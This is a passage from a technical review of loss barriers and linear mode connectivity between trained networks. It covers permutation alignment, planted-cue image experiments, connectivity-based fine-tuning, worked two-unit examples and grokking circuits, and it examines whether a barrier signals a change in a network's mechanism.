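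Lubana and colleagues also trained networks of this kind, with 512 hidden neurons and 50,000 examples, on a simple attribute, a complex one, or both. Two networks that relied on the same attribute could be linearly connected, though for the complex attribute the neurons had to be permuted first. Networks that relied on different attributes could not be linearly connected even after permutation. The same-attribute pairs support the conjecture itself, rather than its converse, but there were only a few of them.

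### Image classifiers with planted cues

For larger networks, Lubana and colleagues needed features that they could control independently of everything else in an image, so they added their own, which they call cues. In CIFAR-10 images, the cue was a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the colour of the box gave the first digit of the class number and its position gave the second. In a third dataset, Dominoes, they attached a picture of a clothing item to each CIFAR-10 image, with one type of item for each class. Only a set proportion of the training images carried the cue, for example 60 or 90 per cent.

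They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 classifiers with and without cues and tested them on four versions of the test images: with the correct cue, with no cue, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a picture from another class. A random cue made no difference to networks trained without cues, but networks trained with cues did much worse, so the two kinds were mechanistically dissimilar by the definition.

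Lubana and colleagues then looked for low-loss paths between one network of each kind. They tried the linear path, the linear path after permutation alignment, and a quadratic curve:

γ(t) = (1 − t)² · θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) · θ₁₂ + t² · θ₂.

The point θ₁₂, which pulls the curve to one side, was trained so that networks along the curve had a low loss. Quadratic paths without a barrier were found, but no linear ones, even after permutation. The quadratic paths were free of barriers only on the kind of data used to find them. On the counterfactual datasets, accuracy changed along the curve, so the networks on it did not share a mechanism.

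This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because separately trained networks usually have a barrier between them whatever they have learned. Yao and colleagues note that linear connection typically requires either a shared start to training or a permutation. Every pair in this experiment combined a network that used the cue with one that ignored it. Without matched pairs that shared a mechanism, one can't tell how much of the barrier would have remained after alignment anyway. Network width could also affect the barrier. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averaging two independently trained networks preserves their test accuracy without any permutation if the networks are wide enough. Like the theorem, the experiment also starts from different mechanisms and looks for a barrier, so it doesn't directly test whether a barrier implies different mechanisms.

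### Before and after fine-tuning

Another experiment comes closer to a training transition because it compares the same network at two points in its training. Lubana and colleagues trained classifiers on images with cues, then fine-tuned them for another 100 epochs on images without cues. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and measured accuracy along the line between the weights before and after fine-tuning, again with permutation alignment.

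With a small or medium learning rate, the network stayed linearly connected to its earlier version on images with cues. It also responded to the counterfactual images much as before, so it still used the cue even though its new training data contained no cues. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network no longer depended on the cue.

This agrees with the conjecture, but a large learning rate also moves the weights further, so it could have caused both the barrier and the change of mechanism without any direct link between the two. These possibilities are partly separated by the condition in which every original training image carried the cue, where a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate. In that condition, the network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so it had to form a new mechanism during fine-tuning.

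The comparison still differs from a transition in two ways. The researchers changed the training data, whereas a transition such as grokking happens on fixed data. They also compared only the start and end of fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the barrier emerged when the network stopped using the cue. Testing a series of checkpoints from the same run for barriers and for use of the cue could have shown this.

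### Creating a barrier on purpose

If a barrier implies a new mechanism, then pushing a network across a barrier should change its mechanism. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It starts from a network that relies on a cue and uses a small set of clean images, meaning images without the cue. The method minimises the sum of three terms:

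total loss = L(θ; clean images) + L_barrier + (1/K) · L_invariance,

where K is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean images. The barrier term is

L_barrier = average over t of | 1 − L(θ(t); images with cues) |,

where θ(t) lies on the line from the new network, at t = 0, to the original one, at t = 1. This term pushes the loss on that line towards 1. Without such a target the loss could grow without limit. The invariance term is

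L_invariance = sum over classes k of ‖ mₖ(images with cues) − mₖ(clean images) ‖²,

where mₖ is the average activity in the network's second-to-last layer for images of class k. It is small when adding the cue makes little difference to that activity.

Lubana and colleagues gave each method 2,500 clean images. The table shows the percentage test accuracy of ResNet-18 networks they had first trained on CIFAR-10 with cues in 60 per cent of the images. In the last column, the picture comes from another class and the cue still indicates the original label, so a network that ignores the cue should score about 10 per cent or less.

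| Method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Wrong picture, correct cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks could classify pictures without a cue but still followed the cue when it was present. After CBFT, the cue made almost no difference. CBFT also kept most of what the network had learned about the pictures, since a network trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images reached only 47.5 per cent accuracy.

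CBFT worked less well on CIFAR-100. With 60 per cent cue data, accuracy was 42.7 per cent without a cue, 65.0 per cent with the correct cue and 36.4 per cent with a random one. The network still used the cue, though less than after medium-rate fine-tuning, where accuracy with random cues was 12.8 per cent.

The researchers also removed one term at a time. On CIFAR-100, removing the barrier term cut accuracy under random cues from 36.4 to 17.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came from that term. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 73.4 to 69.3 per cent. On Dominoes, removing the invariance term left accuracy at 74.2 per cent without a cue but 40.4 per cent with the correct one. The network had learned a new mechanism, as the conjecture predicts, but not a useful one, because it avoided the answer that the cue indicated.

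These are the most direct tests of the conjecture in large networks, because the researchers created the barrier and then checked the mechanism. But some of the change in mechanism could come directly from the barrier term, in which case it would not be evidence about barriers. The term samples t from a broad distribution over the whole line, and about 8 per cent of the samples fall in the tenth of the line nearest the new network. There the term mainly pushes the new network's own loss on images with cues towards 1, which directly discourages the network from using the cue to get the right answer. Sampling t only from the middle of the line would reduce the problem.

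### Circuits, synthetic cues and very wide networks

One objection is that a set of invariances describes how a network responds to inputs, and different internal circuits could produce the same responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes language models in which different components take over an algorithm during training while the algorithm persists. Under the definition of mechanisms by invariances, such a model's mechanism would not have changed.

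The definition also depends on which features the researcher chooses. If the features in the parity task that Lin and Wang used to study grokking are the two whole numbers, a network that has memorised its training pairs and one that has generalised both depend on both numbers, so they count as similar. If the researcher instead describes each number by whether it is odd and by half its value, rounded down, the same two networks count as dissimilar, because only the memorising one depends on the rounded half.

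The definition is still useful because researchers can test invariances without first working out a network's circuits, and because invariances affect how the network will behave on unfamiliar data. Despite the objection, different invariances still imply different computations, since the networks respond differently to some inputs. If the conjecture holds for trained networks, a barrier that no permutation removes would therefore still be evidence of an internal difference. However, shared invariances cannot establish that two networks have the same mechanism.

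A different problem is that Lubana and colleagues deliberately made the planted cues easy to detect, so that networks would rely on them more than on the pictures. They argue that the cues stand in for natural shortcuts such as backgrounds, and they leave tests on more natural data to future work. They also cite the text classifiers of Juneja and colleagues as support from a setting without planted cues. But natural features rarely vary independently. Changing a photograph's background also changes its lighting and colours, so it is harder to tell which feature a network has stopped using.

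The last objection concerns curved paths. Lubana and colleagues state as a proposition that, given enough neurons, a continuous low-loss path always connects two minimisers, even if their mechanisms differ. The network needs one more neuron per layer than the minimum required to fit the data, which they describe as a mild requirement. They rely for this on *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021).

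That result does not cover the case they need. Şimşek and colleagues assume that the smallest network with zero loss is unique except for the order of its neurons, and show that adding one neuron per layer connects all its reordered copies. Every network on these paths computes the same function, so they cannot join a shape classifier to a background classifier. For networks with one hidden layer and certain activation functions, Şimşek and colleagues also prove that no other minimisers exist, but the proof requires infinitely many data points covering the whole input space. With such data there would be no dissimilar minimisers to connect, because a dog in water would already be in the training set. They also note that other researchers have constructed isolated minima for finite datasets.

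Lubana and colleagues cite a second theorem, from *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019), which does apply to finite datasets. It requires the first hidden layer to have twice as many neurons as there are training examples. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the requirement to one more neuron than there are examples. For 50,000 examples, that is 50,001 neurons, about a hundred times as many as Lubana and colleagues' one-hidden-layer networks had. The theorem also excludes ReLU, because it requires an activation function that always increases and can take any value.

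Nguyen also showed that the requirement can't be relaxed further in general. For some training sets, a network with one hidden layer and no more neurons than examples has disconnected minima. The proof swaps two neurons in a network that fits the training data perfectly, which reverses the sign of a determinant computed from the neurons' activity. Any continuous path between the two versions must cross a point where the determinant is zero, and there the network can't fit the data perfectly. So even two networks that compute the same function may have no zero-loss path between them.

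The proposition is therefore unproven for networks of ordinary width. Lubana and colleagues still found quadratic paths in their experiments, and the conjecture is unaffected because it concerns only straight lines.

### Barriers between checkpoints

In their survey, Barez and colleagues apply the conjecture to the study of training. They discuss it alongside branching experiments, which they call forked-run experiments and which compare sibling runs from one checkpoint. They write that, on the mechanistic interpretation, a barrier between two checkpoints suggests that their mechanisms differ, but the absence of one does not guarantee that they are the same.

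The second half of this reading matches the conjecture's logic. The first half is weaker than the conjecture, with "suggests" in place of "must", but also broader, because the conjecture covers only minimisers of the loss on the same dataset. Checkpoints from before and after grokking meet this condition on the training loss, since the network fits its training examples before it groks. Checkpoints of a language model whose loss is still falling usually do not, because the earlier one is not yet a minimiser. The conjecture therefore does not cover a barrier between them, though the barrier may still be informative.

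As evidence for the interpretation, Barez and colleagues cite the experiment with planted cues, in which quadratic paths connected networks with different mechanisms but linear paths did not. That experiment shows that a barrier can separate networks with different mechanisms. Inferring a change of mechanism from a barrier between checkpoints also requires knowing how often barriers appear when the mechanism has stayed the same.

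## How barriers arise without a change of mechanism

A loss barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function in the same way. The smallest example has a single input feature x, which is either +1 or −1, and the network has to output a number with the same sign. Two linear units read the feature through weights u₁ and u₂ and pass the result to the output through weights v₁ and v₂:

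output = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂) · x.

The sum in brackets is the margin, which measures how far the output lies on the correct side of zero. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the usual choice for two-class tasks, and it falls as the margin grows.

Only the first unit contributes to the margin in network A, where u = v = (2, 0), and only the second contributes in network B, where u = v = (0, 2). Both networks have a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. Halfway between them, u = v = (1, 1), which gives a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127, so the barrier is about 0.109. At this midpoint, each unit has half the weights it had in the network that used it. A unit's contribution to the margin is the product of its weights in the two layers, so each unit contributes a quarter of the original margin, and together they contribute half.

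A and B rely on the same feature and have the same circuit, but in different units. Swapping B's units turns B into A and removes the barrier. A barrier measured without reordering the units is therefore not enough to infer a new mechanism. This is consistent with the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues, which excludes barriers that reordering removes.

The effect is large in real networks too. Entezari and colleagues compared reordered copies of one trained network, all of which compute the same function. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that the barriers between these copies had a similar distribution to the barriers between networks trained from different starting weights.

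### Permutation alignment

To move a neuron without changing the network's function, one moves its incoming weights, its bias (a constant added to its input) and its outgoing weights together. If P is the matrix that reorders the neurons of layer ℓ, the new weights and biases are

W′(ℓ) = P · W(ℓ), b′(ℓ) = P · b(ℓ), W′(ℓ+1) = W(ℓ+1) · Pᵀ.

Nobody can try every order. By the count of Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, even a three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements. Activation matching, one of the three methods they compare, finds a good one as follows:

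1. Run both networks on the same training examples and record the activity of every neuron in one layer.
2. Compute how similar each neuron of A is to each neuron of B.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which standard algorithms can do exactly and quickly.
4. Reorder B's neurons to follow the pairing, adjust the next layer's weights to match, and do the same for the other layers.
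5. Measure the loss along the line from A to the reordered B.

Weight matching compares the weights instead and needs no data. This is harder, because reordering one layer changes which weights correspond in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that for more than two layers the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Their approximation finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until no order changes. The third method trains the reordering to lower the loss at the midpoint. It gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

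Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if networks are wide enough, reordering their neurons can remove the barriers between almost all the solutions that SGD finds. Their own search removed nearly all of the barrier only in very wide, shallow networks trained on handwritten digits, and the remaining barrier rose sharply with depth. Ainsworth and colleagues then reported the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, though Kiss and colleagues point out that these networks were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard version. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier but did not remove it. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. SGD did not produce that pair, so it doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that whether reordering can remove a barrier depends on training as well as architecture.

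Later work found that width matters a great deal. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m neurons that learn to imitate another network. As m grows, the barrier left after the best reordering falls, rises and falls again. For large m it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so quadrupling the number of neurons halves it. The evidence at ordinary widths is much less favourable to the conjecture. Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remained between ResNet-20 networks of standard and double width after alignment.

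A barrier that remains after alignment may not reflect a difference in mechanism, because the search may have missed a better order of the neurons. Sharma and colleagues found such a case when they trained two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 and applied weight matching to pairs of checkpoints from the same epoch. Before about epoch 80, weight matching found no order that removed the barrier. But the order they computed from the fully trained networks removed it for almost all of those earlier checkpoints.

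They also tested whether reordering puts all trained networks into one basin, as many accounts of the conjecture suggest. They aligned two networks to a third and measured the barrier between the first two. This barrier was much higher than when the two were aligned directly to each other, though it fell as the networks got wider. Existing results therefore mostly show that alignment can connect networks in pairs.

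### Symmetries beyond reordering

Some pairs of networks compute the same function but have a loss barrier between them however their neurons are ordered. For example, network C has u = v = (−2, 0). The two minus signs cancel, so its margin is 4, the same as A's. C's two units can be ordered in only two ways. In the original order, the weights halfway between A and C are all zero, and the loss there is 0.693, the same as for guessing. Swapping the units raises the midpoint margin to 2 but still leaves a barrier of 0.109.

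ReLU networks don't have this sign symmetry, but their rescaling symmetry can have the same effect. Consider a single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and the loss (1 − w₁w₂)². The settings (0.1, 10) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss. At their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), the product is 25.5 and the loss is about 600. Zhao and colleagues prove that rescaling can make the barrier arbitrarily high in networks of any depth, even after the best reordering of the last hidden layer, but the proof needs very unequal weights. They also show that for networks related by this rescaling, limiting the size of the weights also limits the barrier, and ordinary training tends to keep weights small.

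Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have many more such symmetries. An attention head selects which words to draw on by multiplying a query matrix by a key matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix, and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of that invertible matrix, leaves the product unchanged. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this freedom depends on how the model encodes word order. Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, inserts a rotation between the two matrices. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the freedom from 4,096 adjustable numbers (64 × 64) to 64.

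*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) uses these symmetries to align language models. The method starts from weight matching, then repeatedly picks a random point on the line between the two models, measures the loss there, and adjusts the rotations and rescalings of both models to lower it. These adjustments don't change what either model computes. The table gives the plain-mean barrier on Wikipedia text for pairs of models from Pythia, an openly available family of language models.

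| Alignment | 14 million weights | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned, one model adjusted (earlier method) | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Learned, both models adjusted | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

For models with a billion weights, about 95 per cent of the raw barrier could be removed without changing either model's function. Weight matching alone barely lowered the barrier and sometimes raised it. The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a similarly sized model from another developer. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the course of training could explain the difference.

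Tran and colleagues got a more negative result. When they re-initialised and retrained only the first attention layer of a transformer, the resulting models could be linearly connected. When they re-initialised the whole model, they could connect the results only on small datasets, not on ImageNet or large text collections. But their alignment method compares weights, not the loss along the line between the models. Li and Shen found that approach nearly useless for large models, so the method may have caused the failure. Tran and colleagues also note that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best possible.

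Li and Shen's result shows that most of a raw barrier can come from the choice of coordinates, but a low barrier after learned alignment doesn't show that the aligned models work in the same way. The method searches a huge set of transformations for those that lower the loss on the line between the models, so it might also connect models with different mechanisms. Li and Shen did not test what mechanisms the models use.

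Exact symmetries may not account for all of these barriers. Researchers can stop neurons from being interchangeable by fixing some weights at the same random values in every run. If reordering were the only source of barriers, separately trained copies of such a network should be linearly connected without alignment, but only some are. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because the inputs to a layer usually vary in far fewer directions than the layer has inputs. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel may still get the same information from neighbouring pixels.

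Two neurons with different fixed weights can therefore still compute each other's features on the data the network receives. They may differ in the smallest weights with which they can compute a given feature, which Bürgin and colleagues call the cost. Training favours small weights, so separate runs assign each neuron the same feature only if other assignments would need clearly larger weights. Where the weights needed are similar in size, two runs may put the same features in different neurons. An exact reordering can't undo this, because it would change the network's function on other inputs.

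### What goes wrong inside an averaged network

Symmetries explain why the weights of two similar networks may not correspond. They don't explain why deep networks often fail at the midpoint even after alignment. Jordan and colleagues traced much of this failure to a loss of variation in the neurons' activity. In the first layer, a neuron's input at the midpoint is the average of its inputs in the two original networks. If these have equal variance and correlation ρ, then

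variance at the midpoint = ½ · (1 + ρ) · original variance.

Two perfectly matched neurons have ρ = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues found that ρ is typically about 0.4 after alignment, which leaves 70 per cent of the variance. The next layer receives this weaker signal and weakens it again. If every layer had the same effect, only about 3 per cent of the variance would remain after ten layers. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but measurements showed the same trend. In a fully connected network with 35 layers, the variance fell almost to zero by the end, so the last layers responded in nearly the same way to every input.

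The REPAIR method rescales and shifts each neuron's activity in the averaged network until its mean and standard deviation match the averages of the two original networks. For aligned ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, this cut the barrier from 76 to 20 percentage points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it left a barrier of 1.5 points. Before this correction, the averaged networks evidently still had most of what they needed to classify images, but the signal had become too weak to use.

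REPAIR doesn't remove the barrier on the original line, because a rescaled network no longer lies on that line. The signal shrinks only when matched neurons respond differently, so someone who reads barriers as evidence of mechanism could argue that a correlation of 0.4 between them is an internal difference. This argument works if a mechanism is an internal circuit, but it is weaker if a mechanism is the set of input features a network relies on, since two networks can use the same features while distributing the computation differently across their neurons.

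Another source of barriers is a mismatch between layers. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order. Averaging all the layers gave a barrier of 2.3, about the loss of a random guess among ten classes. When they averaged only one layer and took the others from one of the networks, the barrier at the end of training was at most 0.2. Averaging the first five layers gave a barrier of 0.2 to 0.3, but averaging the first seven gave about 1.4. Averaging the last four gave only 0.2. The barrier came mainly from combining layers in the middle of the network.

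The single unit with loss (1 − w₁w₂)² shows how a barrier can arise without a change of mechanism. Let one network have the weights (0.5, 2) and the other (2, 0.5). Averaging both layers gives a loss of 0.32. Averaging only the second layer and keeping w₁ = 0.5 gives 0.14, but averaging only the first and keeping w₂ = 2 gives 2.25. Each weight is matched to the other weight in its own network, so the loss after averaging depends on which weights stay fixed. Adilova and colleagues prove that in linear networks of any depth the loss is convex along a line that changes only one layer. The loss on that line therefore never exceeds the higher of the losses at its two ends, but one end is a network with a whole layer swapped in from the other network, and it may perform badly.

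These results fit either account of barriers, because a new mechanism could also be spread over several layers. In vision transformers trained from the same starting weights, changing a layer in a random direction did far less harm than moving it the same distance towards another trained network. This is evidence that barriers depend on direction as well as distance, but the effect of direction could come from a difference in mechanism or just from a mismatch between the networks' parts.

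The "peak" that gives *BUMP* its name is a peak in test accuracy, so it is not a source of barriers. Kiss and colleagues aligned 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks, each 16 times the standard width, and moved a tenth of the way from one network towards the other. Accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, then fell towards the midpoint. Without alignment, accuracy dropped slightly, and moving in a random direction produced no gain. The gain was often larger at earlier checkpoints.

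The peak does matter when choosing how to score a path. In a related test, Kiss and colleagues chose the blend that did best on separate validation data, and its test loss was 0.222, against 0.235 for the original networks. If the loss then climbs back to 0.235 in the middle of the path, the weighted score is zero but the convexity gap is about 0.013. Gaps this small can therefore appear even when no blend on the path is worse than the original networks.

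### Two checkpoints of the same run

Almost all of this evidence comes from separately trained networks, whose random starting weights lead neurons in the same position to learn different functions. Within one run, a later checkpoint has the same neurons with changed weights, so reordering could cause a barrier only if neurons swapped functions during training.

A barrier can arise between two checkpoints even if the loss stays constant throughout the run. In the two-unit network, set u = v = (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ). The margin is 4 for every θ, so a run could drift from A, at θ = 0°, to B, at θ = 90°, without changing the function the network computes. The barrier between its first and last checkpoints would still be 0.109. But the loss has no gradient along this curve, so the drift would have to come from noise. The barrier would also nearly vanish between checkpoints close together, and is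 less than 0.001 for checkpoints 9° apart. Zhao and colleagues give a general version of this argument. If a curve of constant loss bends gently, with curvature at most κ, then a straight line between two of its points a distance d apart stays within about κd²/8 of the constant-loss region, so halving d cuts this bound to a quarter.

The best evidence on whether neurons swap roles during training is indirect. Sharma and colleagues took the reordering of neurons that aligned two fully trained VGG-16 networks and applied it to pairs of checkpoints, one from each run, saved at the same point in training. Without alignment, the barrier in classification error between the trained networks was about 70 percentage points. With this reordering, it was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. If the neurons in either run had kept swapping roles, the same reordering should not have worked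 throughout, unless both runs had made the same swaps. This suggests that neurons mostly keep their roles, so reordering is an unlikely explanation for a barrier within a run. The evidence is weaker for early training, when both networks perform poorly and have less accuracy to lose.

Other explanations carry over better. Weight decay, a common training rule that pulls weights towards zero, can move a network along a rescaling symmetry. In the single-unit network, very small gradient steps leave w₁² − w₂² unchanged, but weight decay shrinks it, so a run could go from near (10, 0.1) to near (1, 1) with almost no change in its function. Halfway between those settings the product is about 3 and the loss about 4.1, so there is a high barrier with no new mechanism. With the logistic loss of the two-unit example, however, the same move would produce no barrier, because the midpoint would only have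 a larger margin.

Mismatched layers could also produce a barrier within a run. Adilova and colleagues compared sibling runs that started with identical neurons, and the barrier between them had reached 1.9 by epoch 20. But they did not compare checkpoints from a single run or align the networks, so it is unclear how much of the barrier came from neurons that had drifted apart.

Shrinking activity is harder to separate from a real change of mechanism. If a neuron's inputs at two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9, their variance at the midpoint is still 95 per cent of the original, according to the formula of Jordan and colleagues. A large loss of variance would require many neurons to have changed what they respond to, and that change might well be a new mechanism.

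None of these studies reordered the neurons of one checkpoint to match those of another from the same run and then measured the barrier again. Tools for this test already exist, and REPAIR could be applied to the same pair. If reordering removed most of the barrier, the likely cause would be neurons that had exchanged functions. If the barrier remained after both reordering and REPAIR, two common explanations would become less likely, but rescaling and mismatched layers would still have to be ruled out.

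## How mechanisms can change without a barrier

A network can also switch mechanisms while the loss stays flat along the straight line from its old weights to its new ones. This is consistent with Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, which covers only pairs of networks with a barrier between them.

Take the network with two linear units again, but let each unit read a different feature:

output = v₁u₁x₁ + v₂u₂x₂.

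Each feature is +1 or −1, and in every training example both features equal the label. The features could represent an animal's shape and its background in photographs where the two always agree. On the training data, the margin is still v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ and the loss is still ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

Now compare two checkpoints. Both have u = (2, 2), but v is (2, 0) at the first and (0, 2) at the second. On the line between them v = (2(1 − t), 2t), so

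margin = 4(1 − t) + 4t = 4

at every point. The training loss is 0.018 throughout, and the barrier is exactly zero. Yet the first checkpoint ignores x₂ and the second ignores x₁. A counterfactual dataset reveals the switch. If x₁ is random, it has the wrong sign in half of the examples. There the first checkpoint has a margin of −4 and a loss of about 4.02, which brings its average loss to 2.02. The second checkpoint's loss stays at 0.018.

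| t | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| First feature random | 2.02 | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.018 |
| Second feature random | 0.018 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 1.07 | 2.02 |

There is no barrier on the counterfactual datasets either, because the loss on each one stays below the weighted average of its endpoint losses. Detecting the switch requires comparing the endpoint losses.

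### Why changing only the last layer leaves no barrier

The example is a case of a general rule. Suppose two networks of any size differ only in their last layer, which multiplies the activity h(x) it receives by a matrix W and adds biases b. The results are the logits, one score for each class. Both networks have the same h(x), so the logits on the line between them are

z(t) = [(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁] · h(x) + (1 − t)b₀ + tb₁ = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁.

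The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For an example whose correct class is y, it is

ℓ = ln(Σₖ e^(zₖ)) − z_y.

Let d = z₁ − z₀, and let pₖ be the probability that the network at point t gives to class k, which is e^(zₖ) divided by the sum over all classes. Differentiating twice with respect to t gives

ℓ′(t) = Σₖ pₖdₖ − d_y,

ℓ″(t) = Σₖ pₖdₖ² − (Σₖ pₖdₖ)².

The second expression is the variance of dₖ when class k has probability pₖ. A variance is never negative, so the loss curve never bends downwards, and it can't rise above the straight line that joins its ends:

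ℓ(t) ≤ (1 − t) · ℓ(0) + t · ℓ(1).

Averaging over examples preserves the inequality, so the weighted score and the higher-endpoint score are both zero. The convexity gap is also zero, because the argument applies to every stretch of the line. The argument holds on any dataset, including test and counterfactual data.

The experiments by Lubana and colleagues include a real example. One of the methods they compared with CBFT freezes a trained network, gives it a new last layer and trains only that layer on 2,500 clean images. By the argument above, no barrier can separate the network before and after this retraining. They applied the method to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, 90 per cent of which carried the cue, then tested the networks on images where the cue contradicted the picture. The retrained networks followed the cue on 40.7 per cent of these images, compared with 90.7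 per cent for networks fully fine-tuned at a small learning rate, which tends to leave the old mechanism in place. Retraining the last layer therefore greatly reduced the networks' reliance on the cue but did not eliminate it.

### When both layers change

The same switch can produce a barrier if the weights follow a different path. If the unused unit has zero weights in both layers, u and v both go from (2, 0) to (0, 2). On the training data, the midpoint u = v = (1, 1) performs exactly as it did in the earlier network whose two units read the same feature, so the barrier is again 0.109. We therefore cannot tell from the barrier's height whether the network has switched features or only moved one feature to another unit.

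A single run could pass through all of these settings:

| Checkpoint | u | v | Feature used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | First |
| 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | First |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | Second |
| 4 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | Second |

Only one layer changes between neighbouring checkpoints, and the margin stays at 4. The barrier is zero at each step, including the step from checkpoint 2 to 3, where the network switches features. The barrier is 0.030 between checkpoints 1 and 3 and 0.109 between 1 and 4. A researcher who compared the first and last checkpoints would correctly infer a new mechanism, but could not locate the change by measuring barriers between neighbours.

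The barrier also depends on how confident the network is. If the weights in use were √20 (about 4.5) instead of 2, the margin would be 20 at both ends and 10 at the midpoint. The barrier between checkpoints 1 and 4 would then be about 0.00005, too small to notice in practice, even though both layers had changed.

A defender of barriers as evidence can object that the loss is constant along this route, so its gradient never pushes the network from one feature to the other. Weight decay opposes the first step, which raises the sum of the squared weights from 8 to 12 to prepare a unit that the network does not yet use. For training to take this route, something else would have to favour the second feature.

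### Mechanisms of similar complexity

Lubana and colleagues concede that networks with different mechanisms can be linearly connected. They explain that blending any two solutions of a system of linear equations gives another solution, whatever each one relies on. In their simplified setting, they expect such connections only between mechanisms of similar complexity, such as two that each rely on a feature that separates the classes with a single threshold. Both features in the example above separate the classes this way.

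They consider this case possible in theory but not feasible in practice. They argue that SGD drives networks towards the largest margin available for a given size of weights, and that such a solution uses all equally simple features at once. A network that already relies on both features cannot switch from one to the other.

The two-unit network partly supports this. If one unit can read both features, it can reach a margin of 4 with squared weights that add up to about 5.7, whereas a network that uses only one feature needs at least 8, so keeping weights small favours using both. But if each unit can read only its own feature, the minimum is 8 however much each feature contributes to the margin, and keeping weights small no longer favours using both. The argument also concerns only the solution training ends at, so it doesn't rule out a period in which the network relies mainly on one feature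 and later shifts to another.

A theorem by Lubana and colleagues rules out a linear connection between mechanisms of different complexity, but they overlook an exception. They assume that a neuron active in one network and inactive in the other must bend the output somewhere along the line between them. A neuron whose weights shrink steadily to zero doesn't, because a ReLU neuron's output shrinks in proportion to its weights and reaches zero only at the endpoint.

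Suppose that one network uses only the first half of its neurons, to detect a simple feature, and the other uses only the second half, to detect a complex one. All unused neurons have zero weights. If f₀ and f₁ are the two networks' outputs, the output at point t is

(1 − t) · f₀(x) + t · f₁(x).

Both networks give the right answer on every training example, so every blend does too, and the barrier is zero. Random starting weights rarely leave half of a network exactly idle, so trained networks may seldom meet this condition. But the exception shows that spare capacity matters more than equal complexity. If a network has room for both mechanisms at once, it can shift its reliance from one to the other without raising its loss.

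### Circuits that grow side by side

Grokking is evidence that networks do build mechanisms side by side. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They trained it on 30 per cent of all pairs for 40,000 epochs with strong weight decay. It soon fitted these pairs perfectly but generalised to the others only after about 10,000 epochs.

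They then worked out the algorithm that the finished network uses, so in this study a mechanism is an internal circuit. The network treats addition as rotation around a circle:

1. It represents each input a and b by the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113. It uses only five values of k, the key frequencies.
2. It combines these by trigonometric identities into the sine and cosine of wₖ(a + b).
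3. For each possible answer c, it adds up terms proportional to cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies.

At the right answer every cosine equals 1, so the terms reinforce one another, while at other answers they tend to cancel. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, but removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

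Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to build two measures they could apply to earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the logits, and it falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed. It is low if the network gets its answers by memorising and rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit.

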